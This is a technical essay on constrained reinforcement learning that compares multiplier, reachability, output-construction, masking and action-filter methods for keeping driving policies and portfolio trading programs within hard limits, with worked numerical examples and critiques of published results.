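Choosing the penalty by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Constrained training replaces it with a multiplier λ, and the designer chooses a budget d for the expected cost instead. Write J(reward) for the expected total reward and J(cost) for the expected total cost. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase

L = J(reward) − λ × (J(cost) − d)

and, at intervals, updates the multiplier:

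λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J(cost) − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. From the policy's side, this is the same as training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The calculation about rare accidents therefore still applies, because preventing one-in-a-billion accidents would take a multiplier in the billions.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, an influential early method for deep networks, in 2017. It restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within the budget. Li and colleagues group it with methods that enforce safety only on average.

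*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses multipliers to teach a small robot car to keep its lane. The reward is the distance travelled, and each of the two costs has its own multiplier. The lane cost is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, in decimetres, averaged over the steps of an episode. The collision cost is the number of steps in the episode with a collision. The budgets are 0.5 for the lane cost, or five centimetres, and 0.02 for the collision cost, or an average of one such step per 50 episodes.

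Their printed update has a minus sign where the formula above has a plus. With the minus sign, a car that collided too often would get a smaller penalty for colliding. This doesn't fit their objective, which has the same form as L. Zhang and colleagues print the usual update with a plus. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the trained policies collided less than the ones with a fixed reward.

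Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small simulated loop, using 100 test episodes per method and averaging over two training runs:

| Training | Lane cost (budget 0.5) | Collision cost (budget 0.02) | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, discrete actions | 0.66 | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, discrete actions | 0.99 | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Multipliers, continuous actions | 0.31 | 0.05 | 62.4 |
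| Fixed reward, continuous actions | 1.04 | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The multipliers cut the collision cost by more than half with discrete actions and by about 85% with continuous ones, and the cars also travelled further, but neither policy met the collision budget. The better one exceeded it two and a half times over and was the only one to meet the lane budget.

Meeting both budgets would still be a much weaker guarantee than a hard limit, because an average deviation of five centimetres allows occasional swings over the line.

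However, the budgets do control the policy's behaviour. With a lane budget of 0.5 instead of 0.75, the car steered more often, stayed closer to the centre and covered less distance. Gao and colleagues also ran the trained policy on a real robot on three tracks: a small loop, a zig-zag and a loop with obstacles. They describe the driving as smooth and refer readers to a video for the results. The demonstration shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but it doesn't measure how often the policy breaks a limit.

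### What a zero budget does to the multiplier

A hard limit corresponds to d = 0. Each update then adds η × J(cost) to the multiplier. This amount is never negative, so the multiplier cannot fall.

Early in training, the multiplier rises too fast. Suppose an untrained policy breaks the lane limit on 20 steps per episode and η is 0.1. The multiplier then rises by 2 at each update and reaches 1,000 after 500 updates. Once the policy has learned to steer, the multiplier is still at least 1,000, so a manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a single violating step carries an expected penalty of at least ten points. If overtaking earns less than that, the car will stay behind slow lorries.

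Late in training, the multiplier rises too slowly. If a policy crashes in one run out of 100,000 and η = 1, the multiplier doesn't change after most batches and rises by only 0.00001 per update on average. It would need about ten billion updates to reach 100,000, where the average penalty for this crash rate would be one point per run. A larger η would speed this up but make the early overshoot worse.

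One alternative is a PID controller, which is also used in thermostats and cruise control. It sets the multiplier from the current excess over the budget, the accumulated past excess and the recent trend. With a budget of zero, the accumulated excess can't fall, but the multiplier can, because the current excess shrinks as violations become rarer. Zhang and colleagues note that the controller has more settings to tune and often does no better than the simple update.

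Researchers usually allow some violations. This keeps the multiplier from growing without bound, but the policy is then no longer trained to meet the hard limit.

### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier weights violations equally in every state. According to Zhang and colleagues, this tends to make the policy too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. A weight large enough for a tight bend also magnifies small errors in the predicted cost on a straight road, and so slows the car needlessly.

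Their method trains a second network that outputs a multiplier for each state. Feasible actor-critic, a 2021 method, also did this, but its training swung between unsafe and overly cautious policies. These swings occur partly because the multiplier responds only after the policy has changed. The network makes them worse in two ways. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby. And once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, so the network's multiplier there can become inaccurate and the policy may return to the hazard.

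To stabilise training, Zhang and colleagues calculate the value that each multiplier should have and fit the network to it. If F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violating steps from state s, the target is

max(0, λ(s) + ρ × F(s))

where ρ is a penalty factor that grows during training, up to 5 in their experiments. The policy's objective also contains a term in F², which penalises a new violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up.

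With a strict limit, F is never negative, so each target is at least as high as the current multiplier. This is the same problem as with a zero budget, but it now occurs at every state. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to F ≤ 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too conservative. With ρ = 5, the multiplier then falls by 0.5 at each update for a state without predicted violations and rises by 1 for a state with F = 0.3.

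The tolerance of 0.1 permits a 10% chance of a single violation at the current step. It also permits a violation that is certain to happen 230 steps ahead, because 0.99²³⁰ is just under 0.1. As the car gets closer to that violation, F rises above the tolerance and the penalty takes effect. This is early enough if the car can still recover at that point.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their updates converge to the best policy that satisfies the limit from every starting state. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly and that each update finds the best possible policy. It also assumes that F is convex in the policy, meaning that a blend of two policies is never more dangerous than the two are on average.

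Driving easily violates the convexity assumption. For example, one policy can safely pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but a policy that steers halfway between them hits it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs convexity and that the usual way of obtaining it is hard to extend to limits at every state.

The method was tested on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots must either run within a speed limit or avoid hazards while reaching goals or pressing buttons. It was compared with seven other methods, including a single multiplier, a PID-controlled multiplier and the older multiplier network. Averaged over the tasks, the new method had the best combination of high return and low constraint violation, and its training was steadier.

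It is harder to tell whether violations reached zero, because the results are learning curves and a chart that rescales each task's costs between the lowest and the highest. A zero on that chart means the lowest cost in the comparison, which may still include violations.

Maps of the learned multipliers show that the network learned some of the robot's physics. As the robot's speed increases, the multipliers rise around an obstacle because the robot needs more room to brake. They fall inside the obstacle because a faster robot leaves it sooner and so collects fewer violating steps. This drop would be wrong for a car, since a faster collision does more harm. A cost based on impact speed would avoid the problem.

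### Learning the worst future violation

Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, the constraint function h has different values for a car that stops 5 centimetres from the line and one that stops 40 centimetres away, so near misses are useful for training. Reachability methods train a network to estimate V, the worst value h will reach if the policy acts as safely as possible from now on.

Both Li and colleagues and an emergency-driving study from 2026 fit the network to the target

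(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(next state))

The discount factor γ makes the repeated updates converge to one solution, but it also shortens the warning. Suppose a car will stay 0.3 metres inside the line until, n steps from now, it unavoidably crosses by 0.1 metres. The exact V is +0.1, but the discounted value is −0.3 + 0.4 × γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive only for the last 28 steps before the crossing, or 2.8 seconds in driving. Before that, even a network that had learned its target perfectly would classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable. With γ = 0.999, the warning starts 287 steps before the crossing. Li and colleagues used 0.999 for their aircraft tasks and 0.99 for their speed-limit tasks.

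If V classifies a state as recoverable, Li and colleagues' method looks for the action with the highest reward among those that keep it recoverable. The safe actions can form separate groups, as when a drone can pass an obstacle on either side. A bell curve over these actions would put much of its probability in the middle, where the obstacle is. They therefore use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action in five steps. From nearly the same starting position, their policy sometimes steers left and sometimes right.

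The clearest results come from two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated runner (HalfCheetah) and a simulated swimmer must stay below a speed limit. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the table gives the number of violating steps, averaged over five training runs. CAL and ALGD use a multiplier with a budget of 25 violating steps. RAC, RESPO and Safe Score Matching (Li and colleagues) limit the worst future violation.

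| Method | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 42.0 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 391.7 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Safe Score Matching had close to zero violations on both tasks. RESPO violated the limit more often, even though it trained for ten times as many steps. The reported 0.0 is a rounded average, and its spread of 0.1 between training runs implies that some violations occurred.

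The RAC figure for HalfCheetah comes mostly from two of its five training runs. In these, the learned multiplier fell to about zero, and the policy then broke the limit at almost every step. Since V can be negative, a multiplier based on it can fall as well as rise. This avoids the overshoot but can let the multiplier fall too low. Li and colleagues used their own version of RAC and trained it for a third of the steps in its reference settings, although they retuned it first.

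A speed limit is a fairly easy test, because a policy can usually meet it by slowing down. When a simulated car had to drive to goals around obstacles, about 6.5% of episodes under the default settings contained a violation, even though the obstacles were always in the same places.

Li and colleagues tested 12 versions of the method or its components on a simulated drone that must stay off the ground and within three metres of a central point. Each version started from the same 500 states. The default version broke the limit in 11 episodes. Three versions had no violations, so all 500 starting states were recoverable and the default policy could have avoided its 11 failures. The best of those three finished about 40% further from its target than the default.

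The clean versions differ in how they estimate V. Finding the safest action would mean checking every possible one, so the method compares only the policy's action and several random variations of it. With 32 candidates, there were no violations when the variations were moderate and four when they were larger. Li and colleagues suggest that larger variations lead to actions where the network's estimates are unreliable. Results this irregular are a poor basis for expecting zero violations on another task with the same settings. A policy that breaks the limit in 0.5% of episodes still has about an 8% chance of completing 500 episodes without a violation.

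### Swerving on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a car that meets an obstacle on a slippery road. A swerve that misses the obstacle can still send the car into a spin. The paper's h is therefore a smoothed maximum of two quantities, the overlap between the outlines of the car and the obstacle and a measure of how close the car is to becoming unstable. It is positive whenever either limit is broken.

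The network for V is trained on recordings of a real car in extreme manoeuvres, since trial and error would be dangerous under those conditions. V is defined for the worst possible disturbance at every step, such as the roughest patch of road, but the training target uses whatever next state is in the recording. The network therefore learns from the disturbances that happened to occur on the test track, which may be milder than the worst case.

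Jiang and colleagues then turn V into a cost that is 0 in recoverable states and rises to 1 as the predicted violation grows. They use a PID-controlled multiplier to train a steering policy with a positive budget for the discounted total cost. The cost is based on predicted violations, but the constraint on the policy is still an average. A separate controller holds the speed constant, so the policy can avoid the obstacle only by steering.

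In simulation and in tests with a real vehicle, the policy reportedly reached its goal more often than the comparison methods, swerved more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. For a hard limit, the smallest margin in any run matters most, because a policy that typically keeps larger margins can still occasionally collide.

### What theory can guarantee

Some algorithms are guaranteed to keep a limit at every step, including during training. One such algorithm, by Shi and colleagues, requires a known safe plan and a list of possible next states. It also requires the unknown quantities to be linear, meaning that they are weighted sums of known features.

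A simple case shows why these assumptions help. Suppose a car's sideways acceleration must not exceed 3 metres per second squared, and each degree of steering adds a fixed but unknown amount between 0.5 and 1.5. Driving straight is known to be safe. At first, the algorithm can steer by up to two degrees, because even the highest value gives an acceleration of 3. If it then measures 2.0 at two degrees, with an error of at most 0.2, the amount per degree must be between 0.9 and 1.1. Angles up to 2.7 degrees are then known to be safe too. The algorithm can continue in this way towards the true limit without crossing it.

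Because the relationship is a straight line, a measurement at two degrees helps predict what happens at 2.7. Real tyres follow that line only in gentle manoeuvres. In the tyre model that Jiang and colleagues use, the sideways force stops growing once the tyre slides, so further steering no longer turns the car more sharply. The linear guarantee would therefore fail in emergencies, when the driver most needs it.

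A neural network can represent such a curve, but its error in situations absent from training usually has no known bound. Li and colleagues show how a policy could use such a bound. If the network's estimates of V are never off by more than five centimetres, a policy that accepts only actions with an estimate of −0.05 or lower will never choose one that makes a violation unavoidable. They did not use such a margin in their experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know when such a bound holds.

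More data reduces the network's error but does not eliminate it. Most training data comes from states the current policy visits, so a policy that has become safe produces little new data about dangerous states. The network's estimates therefore remain least reliable in those states, where a mistake would be most serious.

Changed conditions can invalidate even a perfect estimate. The car that drifts towards the line at 0.8 metres per second needs 0.40 metres to stop its drift on a dry road, and 0.56 metres on a wet road where it can slow the drift only half as quickly. At 0.45 metres from the line, it can therefore recover in the dry but not in the wet. If the policy can't observe the road's grip, a network trained in dry weather will predict that the car can recover in both cases.

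### Breaking the limit while learning

Most of these methods have to violate a limit during training to learn about it. Safe Score Matching starts with thousands of random actions, and on the speed-limit tasks its violations peaked within the first 100,000 steps, which would be nearly three hours of driving at ten steps per second. On the swimming task, the policy still averaged 4.6 violating steps per episode a quarter of the way through training, compared with 0.5 at the end.

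Nearly all of this training takes place in a simulator because these violations do no damage there. Gao and colleagues moved their policy to a real robot only after training, and Jiang and colleagues learned V from existing recordings. Both approaches avoid dangerous experiments, but the policy depends on how closely the simulator or recordings match the real road.

A policy that continues learning on the road needs a safe fallback action from the start and a reliable model of what other actions might do. For a car, braking in its lane is often safe, but not on ice or with a lorry close behind. A cap in units is much easier to enforce on a trading program, because the program can check each order in advance and doesn't have to learn the cap from penalties.

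## Building a position cap into the policy's output

Shaping the last stage of the network, a method called output construction, can make a trading policy satisfy a position cap from the first training step. The method suits position caps because the designer can specify the allowed portfolios exactly and the policy chooses among them directly. The set of allowed portfolios is also convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed portfolios satisfies the cap.

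Suppose a fund divides all its money among four stocks, A to D, and may hold at most 40% in each. The allowed portfolios are then all sets of four weights that lie between 0 and 0.40 and sum to 1.

### Weights that sum to one

Most portfolio networks end in a softmax, which turns any list of scores z into positive weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Sood and colleagues use a softmax to rule out borrowing and negative holdings, but it doesn't cap any single stock. With four stocks, if stock A's score is 5 points above each of the other three, A gets 148/151 of the money, or 98%.

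A designer could enforce the cap by limiting the gap between the highest and lowest scores to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The largest possible weight would then be 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. But the fund would also have to keep at least 1/7, or about 14%, in every stock, which excludes many portfolios that the cap allows.

Reinforcement learning also needs some randomness so that the policy tries different portfolios. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces only non-negative weights that sum to 1. The network outputs a positive number for each asset. An asset's average weight is its number divided by the total, and a larger total keeps the draws closer to that average.

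The Dirichlet distribution doesn't enforce a cap either. If all four of its parameters are 1, every portfolio is equally likely, and 4 × 0.6³ − 6 × 0.2³, or about 82%, of draws put more than 40% into at least one stock. When a fund has caps, *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* moves each draw to the nearest portfolio that satisfies them. This brings back the correction step that the distribution otherwise avoids.

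With only one stock and cash, a truncated Gaussian can enforce the cap without a correction. It is a bell curve with everything outside the allowed interval cut off and the rest scaled up so that the total probability is still 1. If the curve is centred on 38% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 34% of draws would exceed 40% without truncation. Reducing those draws to 40% would make the fund hold exactly 40% about a third of the time, whereas truncation spreads that probability over the weights below the cap.

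Theory also supports using this distribution. In *Continuous-Time Optimal Investment with Portfolio Constraints*, Chau, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) studied an investor with one risky and one safe asset whose objective includes a bonus for varied actions. For two standard ways of valuing wealth, they found that the best policy draws the risky asset's weight from a bell curve, truncated if the weight must stay in an interval. Limits also reduced the loss from exploration. With bans on both borrowing and short selling (betting on a falling price), that loss was negligible compared with the case without limits.

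Truncation is harder to apply to several stocks because their weights must sum to 100%. Four separate draws between 0 and 40% could sum to anything up to 160%.

### Correcting a portfolio that breaks the cap

The network can instead output any weights, and a fixed final stage corrects them. Suppose the network outputs 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Stock A is 0.15 over the cap, so the final stage has to move that excess to the other stocks.

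| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Projection | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Scaling towards equal weights | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Projection chooses the allowed portfolio closest to the proposal in straight-line distance, which here means adding 0.05 to each of the other stocks. Proportional redistribution multiplies the other stocks' weights by 0.60/0.45, so B remains five times as large as D. The last method moves in a straight line from the proposal towards 25% in each stock and stops when A reaches the cap.

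All three methods satisfy the cap but produce different portfolios. Projection doubles the fund's position in D, the stock with the lowest weight, while scaling triples it. Proportional redistribution keeps the network's relative portfolio weights among the other stocks, which seems better if those weights contain useful information.

Proportional redistribution sometimes needs more than one round. With starting weights of 0.50, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04 and a cap of 0.40, the first round raises the second stock to 0.456, which is over the cap. The program then has to set the first two stocks to 0.40 and divide the remaining 0.20 proportionally between the other two, which get 0.133 and 0.067.

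### How corrections interfere with learning

Suppose the fund would do better with only 35% in A. If the policy lowers its proposal from 55% to 54%, the corrected portfolio still has 40% in A, so the reward doesn't change. Training that follows the slope of the reward therefore gets no signal to reduce A.

With a softmax and proportional redistribution, A's score has no effect on the final weights while A's proposed weight is above the cap and the others stay below it. With a softmax and projection, A's score still changes how the fund divides its money among the other stocks, but not how much it holds of A. For example, if A's proposed weight rises from 55% to 64%, the softmax shrinks the others to 20%, 12% and 4%, and the projection returns 40% for A and 28%, 20% and 12% for the others.

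In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) call the loss of signal "gradient saturation". Their alternative applies the scaling method in the table, then moves the result slightly further towards a fixed interior portfolio, such as equal weights. If it keeps 90% of the distance from equal weights, the example becomes 0.385, 0.25, 0.205 and 0.16. A more extreme proposal keeps a larger fraction, so A might get 0.393. Different proposals therefore always give different portfolios, even when the proposals exceed the cap.

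The drawback is that the fund can approach the 40% cap but never reach it. The signal also weakens for extreme proposals, because the fraction levels off as it approaches 100%. Schneider and Kuhn report especially good results in portfolio optimisation, but they trained networks directly on a decision's cost, without reinforcement learning.

In *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, Jeon, Huh and colleagues (2025) instead solve a small optimisation problem at every decision. They add a logarithmic barrier to the objective, a term that falls without limit as the portfolio approaches a constraint. In tests with a ban on short selling and a cap on spending, this reduced the policy's error by up to a factor of 100 compared with relying on the network's output function alone. The method remained practical with 100 assets, but it uses an explicit market model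 with known average returns and risks, which real funds have to estimate.

Corrections cause another problem for algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which use the probability of each action to update the policy. For example, a policy might divide a fund between one stock and cash by drawing the stock's share from a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. About 98% of draws exceed the 40% cap, so after correction the fund nearly always holds exactly 40% in the stock. If the program records 40% as the action and looks up its probability on the original curve, it gets the low value for a draw two standard deviations below the centre, even though the outcome is nearly certain.

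After a good return, the update should move the centre slightly up to make the same outcome more likely. The mismatched probability moves it down instead, by about 36 times the correct amount. The program can avoid this error by recording the original draw, such as 53%, and treating the correction as part of the environment. The update is then correct on average but noisier than necessary, because draws of 45% and 55% push the centre in opposite directions even though they lead to the same holding.

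### Masking orders

Some trading policies choose from a short list of orders instead of setting weights. Before the policy chooses, masking removes the orders that would break the cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 shares and the fund holds 850, including unfilled purchases. The network gives a 10% probability to selling 100 shares, 20% to sending no order, 30% to buying 100 and 40% to buying 200. Buying 200 would take the holding to 1,050, so the program sets that order's probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6, which makes them 17%, 33% and 50%. Training should also use these new probabilities.

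Masking doesn't require a convex set, because the program tests each order separately. But it only works for a limited number of options, and ten stocks with five possible orders each give nearly ten million combinations.

Masking a stock can also push another stock over its cap. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* sets the weight of any stock without a current price to zero and reallocates it to the others. If stocks A, B, C and D have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and C stops trading, dividing the other weights by 0.8 raises A to 50%. The program therefore has to apply the mask before the cap. If the fund already owns C, it can't sell the suspended stock, so the program should instead keep C at its current weight and divide only the remaining weight among the others.

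### Splitting the portfolio into parts

The output can also satisfy limits on groups of assets without a correction. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) presents CAOSD, a method that does this for two limits. It first rewrites each cap as a minimum, so a 15% limit on fossil-energy companies becomes an 85% minimum for everything else.

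If the fund must also put at least 30% into green technology, the two minimums add up to 115%. At least 15% therefore has to go into assets that count towards both. CAOSD divides the money as follows:

- 15% goes into assets that count towards both minimums, which here are the green stocks.
- Another 15% goes into green stocks, completing their 30%.
- 55% goes into anything except fossil energy, completing the 85%.
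- The last 15% can go anywhere, so fossil energy can never exceed 15%.

A separate Dirichlet distribution divides each part among its assets. The network draws the parts in order, and the size of a later part can depend on earlier draws. One experiment required at least 23% of the portfolio in Baidu and Qualcomm combined, and at least 32% in Adobe, Starbucks and Qualcomm combined. If the policy puts 23% into Qualcomm, it needs only another 9% to meet the second minimum. Different draws can add up to the same portfolio. Training uses the probabilities of the draws, so it avoids the mismatch that corrections can cause.

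Winkel and colleagues tested CAOSD in 100 experiments, each with two random limits. The portfolios contained cash and 12 stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. They generated the training data with a statistical model based on monthly prices from 2010 to 2020, and used the actual prices of 2021 as a backtest. Three of the four comparison methods penalise violations, RCPO with a multiplier, IPO with a logarithmic barrier and P3O with a penalty term. The fourth picks allowed portfolios at random. The table gives the average return over 12 months, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

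| Method | Simulation | 2021 backtest |
|---|---|---|
| CAOSD | 32.7% (31.9–33.5) | 55.2% (52.2–58.2) |
| P3O | 30.5% (29.6–31.4) | 52.2% (49.2–55.2) |
| RCPO | 29.2% (28.4–29.9) | 49.7% (47.4–52.1) |
| IPO | 21.2% (20.7–21.7) | 35.0% (33.4–36.5) |
| Random | 20.9% (20.1–21.7) | 33.3% (31.1–35.5) |

CAOSD had the highest average return in both settings, so guaranteeing the limits didn't lower average returns relative to the penalty methods. Winkel and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant, but CAOSD's interval overlaps P3O's in the backtest. Both methods faced the same limits in each experiment, so comparing their returns experiment by experiment would be a better test. The backtest also covers only one year, in which even random portfolios gained 33%.

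IPO did little better than random choice, probably because its barrier needs some slack between the expected cost and the budget, and a ban on all violations sets the budget to zero.

CAOSD can't cap all four stocks in the earlier example, because that requires four limits. Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks*, removed this restriction with a method called PASPO, which handles any number of linear limits. It chooses one weight at a time from the interval that still leaves an allowed portfolio:

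1. A can have any weight from 0 to 0.40. Suppose the policy draws 0.40.
2. B can also have any weight from 0 to 0.40, because C and D together could hold the remaining 0.60. Suppose it draws 0.05.
3. That leaves 0.55 for C and D. D can hold at most 0.40, so C must have between 0.15 and 0.40. Suppose it draws 0.20.
4. D gets the remaining 0.35.

When each stock has only its own cap, finding these intervals takes simple arithmetic. For general limits on overlapping groups, PASPO must solve two small optimisation problems per asset, which means nearly 100 per decision for a portfolio of 50.

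The order of the assets affects their average weights at the start of training. With seven assets and no caps, drawing each weight uniformly from its interval gives the first asset 50% on average, the second 25% and the last 1.6%. The policy would then rarely try large positions in the later assets and might settle too early on a poor strategy. PASPO corrects this by sampling portfolios uniformly from the whole allowed set and setting the initial distributions to match them. Winkel and colleagues report that it outperformed existing constrained methods on portfolio optimisation, distributing computing work and an artificial benchmark.

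### A penalty for exceeding the cap

Marzban, Delage and colleagues (2021), in *WaveCorr*, handled a 20% maximum holding with a penalty instead. Their network ends in a softmax, and training subtracts

(M / T) × Σ max(0, weight − 0.20)

from the Sharpe ratio, where M is a large constant, T is the number of steps, and the sum covers all stocks and steps. They write that this "will encourage" the policy to respect the limit.

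A penalty should work better here than it does for rare crashes, because the excess over the cap and the effect of each weight on it can be calculated exactly at every step during training. With a large enough M, exceeding the cap is never worthwhile on the training data. But the softmax can still output a weight of 25% when the network receives unfamiliar prices.

Marzban and colleagues tested the policy on 70 Canadian stocks with ten random initialisations. It returned 20% a year on average with a Sharpe ratio of 1.55, compared with 13% and 1.00 for an earlier network. They report returns, risk and turnover for this test, but not how often a holding exceeded 20%, so the results don't show whether the penalty fully prevented this.

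The more recent *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) also treats investment rules as costs, in a constrained Markov decision process. It notes that common methods for solving such a process aim to bound the expected cost. For a simple cap on each stock, that bound is weaker than necessary, because the policy's output can be constructed so that it always satisfies the cap.

### The same method in driving

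A similar construction can limit a car's speed and position. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed it at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the carmaker Ford. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a truncated Gaussian keeps random variations within the same range. The program then stretches or shrinks this range to fit the actions that are safe in the current state:

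action = lower bound + (output + 1)/2 × (upper bound − lower bound)

Unlike the corrections above, a built-in cap maps each network output to a different action as long as the upper and lower bounds differ, so the network keeps its learning signal.

For speed, the upper bound comes from braking distances. If the car ahead drives at speed v, the gap is g, the minimum safe gap is m, and both cars can brake at b, the bound is

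√(v² + 2b(g − m))

With v = 20 metres per second, g = 30 metres, m = 10 metres and b = 6 metres per second squared, the upper bound is 25.3 metres per second. If the lower bound is zero, an output of 0.5 gives a target speed of 19 metres per second. A second pair of bounds limits the car's sideways position to places where the same braking rule holds for the surrounding traffic.

De Cooman and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. Across ten training runs, the policies with bounds never crashed in an evaluation episode, even at the start of training. The policies without bounds still crashed occasionally after extensive training. They also took about 800,000 steps to reach stable performance, compared with 200,000 for the policies with bounds, which didn't have to learn basic collision avoidance.

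These results depend on the braking rule, which assumes that the car reacts instantly. At 25.3 metres per second, the car would travel another 12.7 metres during a half-second delay, more than the 10-metre safety gap. The rule also assumes that both cars brake equally hard. And the policy sets only a target speed, so if another car cuts in, the bound may drop well below the car's actual speed. A position cap in units doesn't have this kind of problem, because the fund's holding stops growing when the fund stops buying.

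In the same paper's simulated moon landing, looser bounds on the engines prevented many crashes but not all, even though every action respected the bounds. The bounds only helped to stabilise the lander and didn't guarantee a safe landing.

The method also allows only one interval of actions per state. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the designer has to choose a side in advance. De Cooman and colleagues leave multiple intervals to future work. Portfolio weights don't have this problem because their allowed set has no gaps.

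### When the allowed output isn't enough

Building the cap into the policy's output guarantees that the target weights stay within it, but the fund's actual holdings can still exceed it. Trading costs alone can cause a small breach. Suppose the cap is 40%, and a fund worth 100 puts 40 into one stock and pays 0.5 in fees from its cash. The stock then makes up 40/99.5, or 40.2%, of the remaining value. Marzban and colleagues avoid this by calculating the holdings from the value after costs.

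Sood and colleagues round each holding down to whole shares and keep the rest in cash. This can't push a stock above its cap, but it can take a group of stocks slightly below a required minimum.

Price changes between trades can cause a passive breach, and partial fills can prevent the fund from correcting it. Suppose a stock has risen to 44 in a fund worth 104, and the policy sets its new weight to 40%. The fund has to sell 2.4, but if only half the order fills, the stock is still 41.2% of the fund. A partly filled purchase can also leave a fund below a minimum. If a fund has 20% in green stocks and orders enough to reach 30%, filling half the order brings it only to 25%. A fund can also breach a cap if its purchases fill but the sales meant to pay for them don't. Checks outside the policy therefore have to use actual holdings and open orders as well as the target weights.

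The construction also fails when no portfolio meets all the limits. Suppose a fund must put at least 70% into one group of stocks and at least 60% into another, with no stock in both. CAOSD's formula assigns 30% to stocks in both groups, 40% to the first group and 30% to the second. Because no stock is in both groups, the first 30% stays unassigned and the portfolio misses both minimums. Winkel and colleagues prevent this by checking before each experiment that at least one portfolio meets all the limits.

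Some methods, such as the one by Jeon and colleagues, require that at least one portfolio be strictly inside every limit. With four stocks and a 25% cap on each, a fully invested fund has only one allowed portfolio, with every stock exactly at its cap. Projection can still find this portfolio, but a logarithmic barrier can't because the portfolio isn't strictly inside the limits.

If the limits depend on the fund's current holdings, the program needs to check before computing each output, not just once before training, that some trade can satisfy all of them. For example, a fund with 11.8% in a stock can't return to a 10% cap in one step if it may trade only 1% of its value per day. In such cases the program needs a fallback action, such as selling as much of the stock as the trading limit permits.

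## Checking driving actions before they are carried out

The set of safe actions for a car changes at every step as the surrounding traffic moves, so a designer can rarely build it into the policy's output as simply as a trading position cap. An action filter lets the policy propose any action and checks each one before it reaches the steering and brakes. If the filter contains no learned parts, its guarantee depends on how well it predicts the car's motion and other drivers' behaviour, not on how well the policy was trained.

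### How a filter decides

At every step, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts every state that could follow the proposed action, allowing for disturbances such as a slippery patch or another car braking.
2. It tests whether all of those states are recoverable.
3. If they are, it passes the action. If not, it changes the action to the closest one that passes the test, or replaces it with a fallback action.

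Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 36 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 33.3 metres to stop. At its current speed, it covers 2 metres in each 0.1-second step. The policy proposes holding speed. This would leave 34 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter passes the action. At the next step, the policy proposes the same action, which would leave only 32 metres. The filter rejects it and brakes, and the car stops 0.7 metres short of the lorry.

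A filter that checked only for contact at the next step would have let the car continue at full speed until it was two metres from the lorry.

The filter could stop the car in time because it had checked, one step earlier, that stopping would still be possible. The same reasoning covers any number of steps. Suppose the car starts a step with a fallback plan, a sequence of actions that keeps it within the limit. If the filter accepts the policy's proposed action, it has confirmed that a new plan exists from every state that could follow. If it rejects the action, the car carries out the first action of the old plan, and the rest of that plan remains valid. Either way, the car starts the next step with a plan, so if it has one when the drive begins, it has one at every later step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* bases its guarantee on this proof by induction. The guarantee holds even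 if the filter rejects some safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

### Where the induction breaks

The argument fails if the car has no safe plan at the start. For example, if a human driver hands over control 30 metres from the lorry, braking cannot prevent the collision. A filter that only looks for safe actions would find none and might return an error. It needs a separate rule for this case, such as braking as hard as possible, which would reduce the impact speed from 20 metres per second to about 6.

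The filter can also fail because of delay. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds raises the stopping distance to 37.3 metres, so even at 36 metres it is too late to stop. The filter therefore has to predict from where the car will be when the brakes take effect, allowing for its own calculation time as well.

Perception errors have a similar effect. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the lorry by two metres, the filter starts braking at 32 metres instead of 34, and the car hits the lorry at 4 metres per second. The filter can allow for such errors by subtracting the largest possible error from each measured distance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone then has to show that the perception system's errors stay within that bound. No margin helps if the sensors miss the lorry altogether, and if the policy and the filter use the same sensor data, both fail at once.

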